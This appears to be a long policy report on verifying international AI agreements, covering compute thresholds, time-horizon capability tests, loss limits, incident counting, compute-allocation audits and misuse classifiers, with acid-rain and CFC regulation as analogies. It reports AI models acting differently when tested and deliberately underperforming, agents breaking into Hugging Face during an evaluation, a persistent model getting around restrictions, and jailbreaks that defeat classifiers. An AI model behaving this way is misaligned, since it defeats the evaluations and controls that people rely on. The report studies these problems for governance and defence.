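An agreement on AI could limit compute (the computation used to train or run AI), the capabilities of models, or the incidents they cause. Compute is the easiest for an outsider to check, but the same amount produces a more capable model every year. Capability tests measure the danger more directly, but they are hard to standardize, and developers control access to their strongest models. Incidents are evidence of real problems, but they can be counted only after the problems have happened.

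| | Compute | Capabilities | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it counts | Operations in a training run, or hours of chip use | Tasks that a model can complete | Harmful or dangerous events |
| Who can observe it | The developer in detail; other governments can see large data centers | Anyone for public models; the developer and invited evaluators for the rest | Victims who notice, and developers who check their logs |
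| How it tracks danger | Indirectly, and less well each year | More closely, but a capable model may still behave safely | Directly, but after the event |

### Why compute is attractive

Chips are physical objects, so they are easier to control than the other main ingredients of AI, data and algorithms, which people can copy. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) adds that specialized AI chips greatly outperform other hardware, so a developer can't easily do without them. An article in War on the Rocks, a national security magazine, calls monitoring computing power the most straightforward way to verify limits on AI. Data centers and their power supplies are visible from outside, and an agreement could require their owners to hand over logs of chip use.

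Seeing a data center doesn't reveal what its chips are doing, however. For a language model, the number of operations in the main training run is roughly

*C* = 6 × *N* × *D*

where *N* is the number of weights the model uses for each token (a word or part of a word) and *D* is the number of tokens in the training data. Companies usually keep both numbers secret.

Outsiders' estimates of training compute can therefore be badly wrong. In December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed that the company had trained most of that year's Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Vladimir Nesov, a commenter on the forum LessWrong, had assumed that one group of Claude models used 650 billion weights per token and 120 training tokens per weight, or about 3 × 10²⁶ operations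 (*backslashN's Shortform*, 2026). After the disclosure Nesov guessed 450 billion weights and 60 tokens per weight, or about 7 × 10²⁵ operations. The new guess is about a quarter of the old one, and it still relies on Anthropic's own account.

### Why a compute limit drifts

Algorithmic efficiency is how much AI capability a given amount of compute produces. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that it improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, after two years a fixed limit of 10²⁶ operations would allow capability that previously required 3.6 × 10²⁷ operations, or 36 times as many. A ton of sulfur dioxide, by contrast, makes about a ton and a half of sulfuric acid in any year.

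Other estimates of the rate are lower. Scher and colleagues cite one that amounts to a threefold improvement each year. For *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) combined the public training methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025 and compared the resulting models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better models made it 3.7 times as efficient. If those gains multiply, the total is 44-fold in six years, or about 1.9-fold a year. But Patel and Han's largest runs used 10¹⁹ operations, a ten-millionth of 10²⁶, and their study left out the later stages of training, so frontier companies may be improving faster.

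| Efficiency gain per year | What 10²⁶ operations buy after two years, in today's operations | Limit that would hold capability steady |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9-fold (Patel and Han) | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | 2.8 × 10²⁵ |
| 3-fold (cited by Scher and colleagues) | 9 × 10²⁶ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ |
| 6-fold (Ho and colleagues) | 3.6 × 10²⁷ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ |

A law could lower its limit automatically every year, but lawmakers would have to guess the rate. If they assumed threefold a year and the true rate was sixfold, the limit would be four times too loose after two years.

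Lowering the limit also makes it harder to police. If a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a 90-day run of 10²⁶ operations needs about 32,000 chips, which would be hard to hide. After two years of sixfold improvement a year, a developer could get the same result with about 900 chips.

Even an operation isn't a perfectly fixed unit, because its precision can vary. Chips can do less precise arithmetic faster. Nesov notes the speedup is about twofold on older Nvidia chips but 4.4-fold on the newer Rubin, so the same number of chip-hours can mean very different numbers of operations.

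### Compute thresholds in law

Governments already use compute thresholds. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI developers, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations. The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk.

Anthropic now thinks California's training-compute threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs is too high. The company called that figure a starting point when it supported SB 53, but since June 2026 it has recommended 10²⁵, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that a 10²⁶ threshold alone could miss capable models, and that relying on it had left the Hugging Face incident, a break-in by AI agents in July 2026, outside regulation. He expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than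 most developers because the company believes it trains models more efficiently. Outsiders can't check that belief while Anthropic's competitors keep their figures secret.

backslashN, who started the LessWrong thread, saw Anthropic's disclosure as bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring compute. One such proposal, Plan A, would make advances in algorithms public, assuming that inspectors could watch every cluster of chips big enough to exploit them. If a frontier model takes less compute than the plan's designers thought, smaller unmonitored clusters become dangerous sooner. Nesov replied that Anthropic had said "most" models, so its strongest ones may have used more compute. If one of them took 3 × 10²⁶ operations and new methods are three times as efficient, reproducing it would still take 10²⁶. That is reassuring for now, but another threefold improvement would cut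 the requirement to about 3 × 10²⁵.

Compute is only a stand-in for danger. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) explains that an ideal agreement might approve systems based on a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe. The paper uses compute thresholds instead because researchers don't yet understand AI safety well enough.

### Measuring what models can do

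The best-known measure of capability comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time humans typically take on tasks that the model completes half the time. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, has the model try the same tasks, and fits a curve to the results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*β*(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*)))

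Here *t* is the time a human takes to do a task, *h* is the model's time horizon, and *β* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If *h* is 8 hours and *β* is 0.6 (both invented), the model succeeds on 86% of one-hour tasks and 50% of eight-hour tasks. Its success rate reaches 80% only on tasks of about an hour and a half or less.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), an update from METR, reports that time horizons on its largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers. At that rate, the horizon would grow roughly tenfold in a year, to 270 hours, or almost seven working weeks. Evaluators would then have to pay skilled people for weeks to time a single attempt. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), covering last winter, already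 described even an expanded set of tasks as nearly saturated, meaning that the best models could do almost all of it.

Some important work is also hard to score. A computer can check whether a program runs, but it can't easily check whether someone has picked a good research question. METR therefore added tasks that call for judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that in one of these, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. Models have still improved at this, from "clearly below the bar" a year ago to "borderline above the bar" for newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

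Another problem is that models can often detect when they are being tested. According to the METR progress report, they can and do deliberately behave better during tests. They may also deliberately underperform on tests of ability. American smokestack monitoring had to guard against dishonest operators, but the smoke itself couldn't change in response to being measured.

Time horizons show a trend more reliably than a level, but a legal limit has to be set at a level. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long humans take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A model with a measured horizon of 24 hours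 could then have a true horizon as low as 10 hours or as high as 55, so its developer could easily dispute a 30-hour limit.

The time humans take to do a task is also an uneven unit of difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to estimate how much harder tasks become for AI as they take humans longer. Difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues more broadly that AI capability has no scale on which each step means the same amount, as it does in degrees Celsius.

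Results on test tasks may also be a poor guide to performance in ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons that forecasters derive from benchmarks with figures from inside two companies, at an 80% success rate. The benchmark-based horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Both sets of numbers could be right because the tasks were different, but a regulator would have to decide which set the law refers to.

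### Limiting pretraining loss

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November 2026 that companies pace themselves with a simpler number. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and pretraining loss measures how badly it predicts:

loss = −(1/*n*) × Σ log *p*ᵢ

where *p*ᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, and *n* is the number of tokens. A lower loss means better predictions. Companies would agree not to go below a certain loss until they had become better at understanding and monitoring their models.

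Unlike operations, loss reflects better algorithms as well as more compute, so it fixes part of the drift problem. But Kaplan points out that loss doesn't depend on the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which models learn to write code and solve problems. In his examples, given in Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model but scored 137, while o3 scored 149. The comparison is rough, because companies calculate loss on different datasets and Anthropic didn't run all the capability tests in the same way.

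A limit on loss alone could also encourage companies to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks could make models less safe. Anthropic would rather combine tests of what the finished model can do, how well it can escape monitoring, and how much AI contributes to developing the next model.

Some of those measurements require access to a company's secrets. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) includes its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers move faster. Readers can't weigh what was removed, and a Chinese government reader would have even less reason to trust the conclusions.

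### Counting incidents

The United States and China have made the most progress on measuring incidents, because they already have a channel for reporting them. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that the proposal was for incidents that threaten national security. The two governments still have no agreed definition of such incidents.

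The number of incidents depends on how a regulator defines one. For example, in July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A regulator could count this as one incident or count every agent that took part. The victim of a break-in also can't see why the agents did it. To investigate the case, METR had to examine the agents' behavior, their reasoning and how they worked together.

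Incident counts also rise when more people use AI or when companies report more honestly, so a country with more reports may not be more dangerous. For the worst risks, the count may stay at zero until a catastrophe happens. If the chance of a catastrophe were 5% a year, there would still be about a 60% chance of ten years without one. Incident reports help show how safeguards fail, but they would be a poor basis for a limit.

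### Verified compute allocation disclosure

A newer proposal is to measure what companies use their compute for, instead of the size of each training run. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) argues that companies should regularly report how much of their compute goes to AI research, safety research and serving customers, and that outside auditors should check the reports. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes how this could work.

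1. **Logging.** The company records every job that runs on its chips, with the number of chip-hours, the type of chip, when it ran and who ran it. Research jobs also need a record of their code and data. When the company runs a finished model, it records which model it was and whether the output will help train another one.
2. **Classification.** The company converts different chips into a common unit, such as the equivalent number of hours on an Nvidia H100. AI and human reviewers then separate work that makes AI more capable from work that doesn't. A project that improves both safety and capabilities counts as capabilities work. The company also estimates how much compute sat idle.
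3. **Publication.** The company publishes the shares, perhaps every two weeks, with its methods, its unresolved discrepancies and an estimated error rate. It also describes a random sample of, say, 30 projects that it classified as non-capabilities work. Projects that use more compute are more likely to appear in the sample.
4. **Audit.** An outside auditor checks the disclosure. As Lifland explains, this means checking that the compute the auditor can see goes where the company says, and that there isn't other compute the auditor can't see.

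In Dean and Larsen's example of a company that isn't slowing down, 64% of compute goes to capabilities research, 19% to customers, 4% to classifiers that check for misuse, and 4% to other research, while 7% is idle. The remaining 2% serves customers but also feeds back into training, which brings the capabilities share to 66%. In their example of a company that is slowing down, capabilities work takes 20% and customers get 51%. The company could therefore keep earning money from its chips while it did less capabilities research.

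Checking a random sample takes little work. If 5% of the compute labeled as non-capabilities work is really capabilities work, and the auditor would recognize it from the description, a sample of 30 would include at least one such project 79% of the time (1 − 0.95³⁰). If only 1% were mislabeled, one report would reveal it 26% of the time, but a year of fortnightly reports almost certainly would. The check is weakest in relying on the auditor to recognize capabilities research, which Dean and Larsen admit is hard to define precisely.

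Dean and Larsen don't think the basic version is robust enough to verify a slowdown. A company under pressure could misclassify work or use compute that auditors don't know about, and its executives might not know what their own staff were doing. Dean and Larsen argue that additional measures could limit the error to about 6%, even if companies tried hard to get around the rules. This is their own estimate, not the result of auditing a company, and it depends on companies adopting the measures and auditors carrying them out well. If the 6% refers to total compute, a company that reported using 20% for capabilities work might really be using 26%, almost a third more.

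Reporting only shares of compute also wouldn't reveal how much capabilities research a company does. A company that cut the share it uses for this research from two thirds to 20% could still do about as much as before if it grew from 100 chips to 330. An agreement would therefore need to count total compute as well, and Lifland wants auditors to verify that total.

Unlike a limit on training runs, a cap on research compute addresses one cause of the drift by slowing the experiments companies use to improve their algorithms. If a rule only delays big training runs, companies can keep making these improvements in small experiments. Lifland calls the result a "software overhang", because the unused improvements pile up and could produce a sudden jump when training resumes. Others could also steal them in the meantime. But AI now does some of the research, so each chip-hour of research may become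 more productive, and the cap could become less effective over time.

Anthropic has started the reporting without waiting for a law to require it. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a snapshot of how the company allocates its compute, along with measures of how much of its research AI performs and how well it oversees its AI agents. Anthropic also plans to embed evaluators from several outside organizations. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) warns that self-reporting doesn't replace outside checks. A smokestack operator's fuel records had the same limitation.

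### What could the United States and China check?

Two rival governments can't rely on an auditor that only one of them trusts. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), published by the Safe AI Forum, discusses how to turn broad goals into claims that each country could check. An inspector could test the claim that a particular data center did no large training runs in March, but "AI remains under human control" is too vague to inspect. The paper treats oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification as complementary.

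Oversight depends on people with access, such as auditors, inspectors and employees who can report violations safely. It can cover almost any subject, including the purpose of a research project, but an inspector may learn secrets and an employee may be afraid to talk.

Proof-based methods use technical evidence that someone can check without trusting whoever supplied it. For example, a chip could produce a cryptographic record that shows whether its work broke a rule but doesn't reveal the model. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* recommends defining a narrow set of claims for outsiders to check while companies keep their weights, training data and customer data private. But a proof about one chip can't rule out another chip somewhere else.

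Infrastructure-based methods involve monitoring physical things like chips, buildings and power supplies. They most resemble EMEP's sampling stations, because some work without the monitored country's permission. They are good at finding large data centers but much worse at showing what happens inside.

Harack and colleagues propose combining the last two. Each country would install simple verification devices in its data centers, and the two countries would set up a shared data center that both had inspected. That center could check sensitive records and reveal only whether each country had followed the rules. Their July 2025 report estimates which agreements governments could already verify and which they could verify after five years of serious effort.

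| Agreement | In 2025 | After five years of effort |
|---|---|---|
| Share knowledge of AI risks | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | The same |
| Pool resources for a common goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detect and respond to AI emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulate computation in data centers | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

The estimates allow for rapid progress in algorithms and for developers spreading training across small data centers. But if efficiency improved sixfold every year, the fastest estimated rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train at the start would take only about 1.3 × 10²² after five years. A system designed to watch today's largest data centers could then miss the training of such models, because it could be done elsewhere.

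Leaving verification until later can weaken a treaty. According to War on the Rocks, talks on a complete ban on nuclear tests failed in 1963, and the treaty signed that year left out underground tests, the ones that needed intrusive inspections. An AI agreement could similarly cover large commercial data centers but leave out military ones. In the 1980s, by contrast, better methods of verifying missiles helped make the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 possible. Harack and colleagues cite this as a reason to develop tools for verifying AI agreements before governments want one.

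Some tools for verifying AI development already exist. Satellites can find large data centers, companies can log their own chip use, and outside evaluators test public models and sometimes examine private ones. Independent audits of compute allocation are still a proposal. The devices and shared data center that would let rival governments check each other's training runs still need years of work. Shih and colleagues say finding practical arrangements will take further research and testing.

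The governments also need people to operate them. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* notes that many Chinese ministries and agencies have a stake in AI, but none has clear authority to evaluate the risks of frontier systems. It expects the two countries to spend at least one to two years building a mixture of technical and political channels rather than a single arms control treaty.

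## Why did cutting sulfur and CFCs cost so little?

Cutting sulfur was cheap in the United States mainly because power plants could burn low-sulfur coal, which had become much cheaper to transport for reasons unrelated to acid rain. CFCs were cheap to replace because similar chemicals could work in most of the same uses, although companies got many of those chemicals ready for sale only once they expected regulation.

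### Four ways to cut sulfur

A power plant can clean its smoke, burn coal with less sulfur, blend cleaner coal with dirtier coal, or run less.

A scrubber cleans the smoke. In the most common type, the smoke passes through a spray of water and powdered limestone, which turns the sulfur dioxide into gypsum, the mineral in plasterboard:

2 CaCO₃ + 2 SO₂ + O₂ + 4 H₂O → 2 (CaSO₄·2H₂O) + 2 CO₂

American rules from 1978 required new coal plants to remove 90% of their sulfur dioxide, or 70% if they burned low-sulfur coal. *Cost Savings, Market Performance, and Economic Benefits* (Burtraw, 1998) explains that only a scrubber could remove that much. Without a scrubber, the example plant would emit 142,500 tonnes of sulfur dioxide a year. To capture 90% of that, it would need about 200,000 tonnes of limestone and would produce about 345,000 tonnes of gypsum.

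A plant that switches to cleaner coal avoids most of this. The Powder River Basin in Wyoming and Montana has the cleanest coal of the big American deposits, and the cheapest to mine. But a pound of it gives only about 70% as much heat as a pound of Illinois coal, and it can catch fire on its own. *What Explains the Increased Utilization of Powder River Basin Coal* (Gerking and Hamilton, 2008) notes that plants that blend it with eastern coal need separate storage and mixing equipment, and have more ash to dispose of.

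Suppose eastern coal releases 5 pounds of sulfur dioxide per million British thermal units (Btu) of heat, and western coal releases 1 pound. A plant that burns eastern coal would have to switch to western coal for five eighths of its heat to reach 2.5 pounds, the rate the US sulfur trading program used to set most plants' first allowances. Western coal contains less heat per pound, so it would make up 70% of the coal by weight, and the plant would burn about 27% more coal in total than it did with eastern coal alone.

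Running a dirty plant less reduces total emissions only if the plant that replaces its output is cleaner. The program let a utility enroll the replacement plant, which then needed allowances for its emissions as well.

The program's first phase began in 1995 with 261 generating units, most of them old and dirty. *The Effects of Title IV of the Clean Air Act Amendments* (Energy Information Administration, 1997) compares their emissions in 1985 and 1995.

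| Main method | Units | Share of units | Emissions, 1985 to 1995 (million tons) | Share of the reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switching or blending coal | 136 | 52% | 4.77 to 1.92 | 59% |
| Buying or otherwise obtaining allowances | 83 | 32% | 2.64 to 2.22 | 9% |
| Scrubbers | 27 | 10% | 1.64 to 0.28 | 28% |
| Closing the unit | 7 | 3% | 0.12 to 0 | 2% |
| Other, such as switching to gas | 8 | 3% | 0.13 to 0.02 | 2% |

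Emissions from units with scrubbers fell by 83%. These units cut an average of about 50,000 tons each, compared with 21,000 tons for units that switched coals. But the Energy Information Administration put the cost of scrubbing at $322 a ton, and the cost of converting a plant to western coal at $113 a ton.

### Cheaper trains

Until 1976 a federal agency set the price of moving freight by rail. Laws passed in 1976 and 1980 let the railroads set their own rates and sign private contracts with customers. The average rate for carrying Powder River Basin coal to Midwestern power plants fell by more than half between 1979 and 1993, according to *The SO2 Allowance Trading System* (Schmalensee and Stavins, 2012).

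This mattered because freight made up as much as 80% of what power plants paid for this coal. If coal costs $50 a ton delivered and $40 of that is freight, halving the freight rate cuts the price to $30. Gerking and Hamilton report that the coal's price at the mine also fell, by 64% after inflation between 1985 and 2000.

Many plants therefore had a reason to switch before the law required it. *The declining trend in sulfur dioxide emissions* (Ellerman and Montero, 1998) found that utilities' emissions fell between 1985 and 1993, mostly because rail transport became cheaper. Schmalensee and Stavins cite an estimate that railroad deregulation caused about a third of the reductions in the program's early years, and that the program itself caused the other two thirds.

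The railroads' share could be larger. *Ex Post Evaluation of Tradable Permits* (Ellerman 2003) explains that these estimates assume each plant's emission rate would have stayed at its level just before the program. If western coal would have kept spreading anyway, the estimates give the program too much credit. Gerking and Hamilton studied 353 delivery routes and found that the plants the 1990 law singled out bought no more Powder River Basin coal than other plants at the same distance.

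But those plants could also comply by buying low-sulfur coal from Appalachia, and the timing suggests that the law caused much of the fall in emissions. According to the Energy Information Administration, emissions from all first-phase units, including some that utilities had added, fell from 8.0 million tons in 1994 to 5.3 million in 1995, the year the program began. Other plants' emissions rose slightly. Freight rates had been falling for years, so they can't easily explain a sudden drop at only one group of plants.

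Deregulation also helped because the law let plants choose how to comply. If Congress had required scrubbers, plants would have had much less use for the cheap coal.

### Forecasts and actual costs

Congress considered more than seventy acid rain bills in the 1980s, and the cost forecasts depended on which bill the forecaster had in mind. Most of the figures below come from Burtraw. They are in 1995 dollars, except those from the 1989 testimony, which the Center for American Progress quotes without adjusting for inflation.

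| Year of forecast | Policy | Forecaster | Billion dollars a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1983 | Scrubbers at the 50 dirtiest plants | Government | 7.9 |
| 1983 | The same | Industry | 11.5 |
| 1986 | An average emission rate for each company | Government | 3.4–6.2 |
| 1986 | The same | Industry | 7.5 |
| 1989 | The bill that led to the trading program | Industry | 5.5, rising to 7.1 |
| 1990 | The trading program, by 2010 | Consultants for the EPA | 1.9–5.5 |
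| 1998 | The trading program, by 2010 | Burtraw and colleagues | 1.0 |

The Energy Information Administration estimated the cost of cutting sulfur in 1995 at $836 million, or 0.6% of investor-owned utilities' operating expenses. That was for the easier first phase, so it isn't directly comparable with the forecasts for 2010.

Sulfur allowances sold for about $100 in 1997, roughly the price implied by Burtraw's estimate of costs in 2010. Serious forecasts were mostly about the cost once the full cap took effect, around 2010. Companies could save allowances for later, so the 1997 price reflected that future cost minus years of interest. Burtraw estimated that the most expensive ton in 2010 would cost $291, which at 8% interest was worth roughly $100 in 1997. *The cost of reducing utility SO2 emissions* (Smith, Platt and Ellerman, 1998) uses the term "apples-to-oranges" for the common claim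 that the program cost a tenth or less of what experts had predicted. Carol Browner, then head of the EPA, made such a comparison in 1997 when she said industry had expected allowances to cost $1,500 and they were selling for less than $100.

The early cost forecasts were too high, but not wildly so. In a fairer comparison, Smith and colleagues put the forecasts of average cost at $225–500 a ton and the actual average at about $200. Burtraw found that expected costs had fallen by almost half from what Congress was told in 1990.

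Cheaper coal and better technology explain much of the difference. In a simulation that Burtraw describes, cutting the most expensive ton costs $560 with the fuel prices and technology of 1989, $436 with those of 1995, and $291 with the technology expected in 2010 and some other changes, such as more gas plants. *Sulfur Dioxide Control* (Carlson and colleagues, 2000) found that technical progress and cheaper low-sulfur coal had more than halved the cost of cutting an extra ton since 1985 at plants that used such coal. Trading itself saved about $250 million in 2002, according to *The Market for Sulfur Dioxide Allowances* (Chan, Chupp and colleagues, 2015).

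The cost to the economy also exceeds what utilities spend on controls. Higher electricity prices reduce what wages can buy, which slightly discourages work, and income taxes increase the resulting loss. Burtraw cites an estimate by Goulder and colleagues that this effect would add $1.06 billion a year in the second phase. That is a large addition to utilities' costs, but it is small compared with the benefits.

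### Benefits that few people expected

In one prominent 1990 estimate, the program's benefits were about equal to its costs. Schmalensee and Stavins report later estimates of $59–116 billion a year in benefits, against $0.5–2 billion in costs (in 2000 dollars), so even the lowest benefit estimate is about 30 times the highest cost estimate.

| Annual benefit | Billion dollars |
|---|---|
| Fewer early deaths | 50–100 |
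| Less illness | 3–7 |
| Clearer air in parks and other scenic places | 2–3 |
| Clearer air where people live | 2–3 |
| Healthier lakes, forests and other ecosystems | 0.5 |

Almost all of this comes from fine particles. Sulfur dioxide turns into sulfate particles less than 2.5 micrometers across, small enough for people to breathe deep into their lungs. Schmalensee and Stavins say that health accounts for more than 95% of the benefits, although the items in their table work out to slightly above 90%. Lakes and forests, which the law was meant to protect, account for less than 1%, partly because they recover slowly.

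Lawmakers had some idea of the health gains but mostly hadn't counted on them. Ellerman lists fine particles among the motives for the law, since researchers were beginning to link them to illness. According to a commentary in Resources, the magazine of a Washington research institute, scientists knew of the danger by 1990, but it gave the program little of its political momentum.

The benefit figures are uncertain because they depend on how many deaths the particles cause and what value economists put on avoiding one. But if the figures were ten times too high, the benefits would still be $6–12 billion a year, at least three times the highest cost estimate. Without the health gains, the benefits in the table still add up to $4.5–6.5 billion a year, which is more than the program cost, though most of that is from clearer air. The gains to lakes, forests and other ecosystems are $0.5 billion,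 which only matches the lowest cost estimate.

### Did CFC substitutes come before or after regulation?

CFCs contain only carbon, chlorine and fluorine, and the chlorine destroys ozone. To replace them, chemists looked for similar molecules with less chlorine. CFC-12, a common refrigerant, has two chlorine atoms. Swapping one for hydrogen gives HCFC-22, which does less damage to ozone, and swapping both gives HFC-32, which has no chlorine.

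Chemists had known about such molecules for decades. DuPont, the biggest CFC producer, identified one, HFC-134a, as a replacement in 1976 and patented a way to make it in 1980, Dialogue Earth reports. But DuPont and others stopped most of this research around 1981. Manufacturers expected the substitutes to cost two to five times as much as CFCs, and regulation no longer seemed likely, according to *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements* (Dugoua, 2023).

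When governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, CFCs were easier to replace in some uses than in others. Spray cans could use pumps instead, and factories could recycle more of the CFCs they used. HCFC-22 was already in large-scale production, and in 1988 American regulators approved it for fast-food packaging. Replacing CFCs in refrigerators and car air conditioners was harder. In March 1988 the Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry* reported that HFC-134a, a possible substitute, still needed at least five years of safety tests. DuPont sold its first HFC refrigerants in 1991, according to the trade publication ACHR News.

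Sunstein argues that American manufacturers had already started moving to CFC substitutes, so the Montreal Protocol suited them. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, thought the treaty had pushed industry to do things it had considered impossible two years earlier.

Dugoua tested this by counting patents and scientific articles that mentioned 14 possible substitutes and comparing them with those about other industrial chemicals unrelated to ozone. After 1987, patents on the substitutes rose by about 400% and articles by about 500% relative to the comparison group. A synthetic control, the method Isaksen used for sulfur, gave smaller increases of 135% for patents and 180% for articles.

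Companies seem to have done most of the work after the treaty was signed, though they might have made a breakthrough earlier and kept it secret until the treaty was certain. European producers suspected DuPont of something like this. If companies had been holding back inventions, Dugoua would expect a burst of patents right after the signing, because chemicals are easy to copy and a competitor could have patented the same idea first. Instead, patents rose gradually. DuPont did apply for more than 20 around that time, so it may have held a few ideas back.

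The treaty's effect is harder to separate from the effects of other events at the time. The discovery of the ozone hole in 1985 had already made regulation more likely, and in March 1988 scientists established that CFCs had caused it. Dugoua found that patents also rose for substitutes that consumers never saw, so public pressure probably wasn't the main cause. But companies may still have been responding to regulation they expected from their own governments.

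DuPont's change of position suggests that expecting regulation was enough to start work on substitutes. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) describes how the company began supporting international limits in 1986, before it had a replacement ready for most uses. CFCs had become a low-profit business, while the substitutes would sell for five to ten times as much and fewer companies could make them. DuPont knew roughly which chemicals it could make, but nobody would buy them while CFCs were still available, so it needed governments to create the market.

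Customers could afford the higher prices because CFCs were a tiny part of what they were buying. If a $500 refrigerator contains $2 worth of CFCs, a substitute that costs ten times as much adds $18 to its price, or less than 4%. Governments could also start with the easy cuts. They set a 50% target in 1987 and agreed on a complete phase-out only in the 1990s, when companies knew more about the substitutes.

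### Keeping the service without the harm

People wanted electricity and refrigeration, and neither depended on the substance that did the damage. A power plant produces the same electricity with the sulfur removed. A refrigerator needs a fluid that evaporates at the right temperature, but the fluid doesn't have to contain chlorine. Carbon is harder to remove from power generation because it is the fuel itself.

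Even so, few companies would have paid for scrubbers or CFC substitutes without regulation, because continuing to pollute was cheaper for them. The HFCs that replaced CFCs don't damage the ozone layer, but many are powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 the members of the Montreal Protocol agreed to cut those too.

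## Is there a cheap way to reduce AI risk?

Developers can cheaply reduce one kind of misuse. Adding about 1% to the computing that a model needs can make it much harder to get the model's help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. But nobody knows how to remove the risk of losing control of an AI system. Competitive pressure eases only if developers slow down, which would probably cost far more than sulfur controls did.

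### Is the danger separable from the usefulness?

Power stations sell electricity, and the sulfur in their coal was an unwanted impurity. But the capability that AI companies sell is also what makes an AI system dangerous. In computer security, for example, AI that helps defenders find and fix weaknesses in software can also help attackers exploit them, as OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* notes.

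Harmful requests are easier to separate from legitimate ones in some fields than in others. Few customers need instructions for making nerve gas, so a developer can block requests for them and lose almost no business. But searching a program for weaknesses is the same work whether the person asking wants to repair it or break into it, so blocking those requests would hurt defenders too.

AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, raise the same difficulty. Customers want an agent that keeps trying when something goes wrong, but such an agent may also try to get around restrictions. In September 2026, OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that had become more persistent in completing tasks. The company had to balance that persistence against unauthorized behavior, as Beaumont reported in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026).

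### What misuse filters cost

The best cost figures come from Anthropic, which runs filters called classifiers alongside its Claude models. These score conversations for signs that someone is seeking help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Attackers try to get past them with jailbreaks, which are prompts that defeat a model's safeguards. A universal jailbreak works on most questions about a subject.

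The first version made the model considerably more expensive to run. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that it added 23.7% to the compute required and refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary conversations. Outsiders whom Anthropic paid to attack this version found one universal jailbreak, according to the company's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers*.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe a much cheaper system. It works in three steps:

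1. As the model writes its answer, a probe scores the model's internal activity at every token. The probe only adds up numbers that the model has already calculated, so it costs almost nothing.
2. If the score is high, which happens for about 5.5% of traffic, a separate classifier examines the whole exchange.
3. The system combines the two scores, giving the probe slightly more weight, and stops the answer if the result is too high.

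The table compares this system with an older one and two intermediate designs. A serious flaw is an attack that gets detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions.

| System | Compute cost (older system = 100) | Serious flaws per million attacks | Real requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older system | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
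| Two classifiers, the cheaper one first | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe first, then a classifier | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

If the older system in the table added the same 23.7% to compute as the published one, the new system adds only about 0.8%. It refuses one request in 2,000, and nearly all of these refusals are probably mistakes. If one request in a million were dangerous, the system would refuse 500 requests to stop that one. Most users would still rarely notice the refusals.

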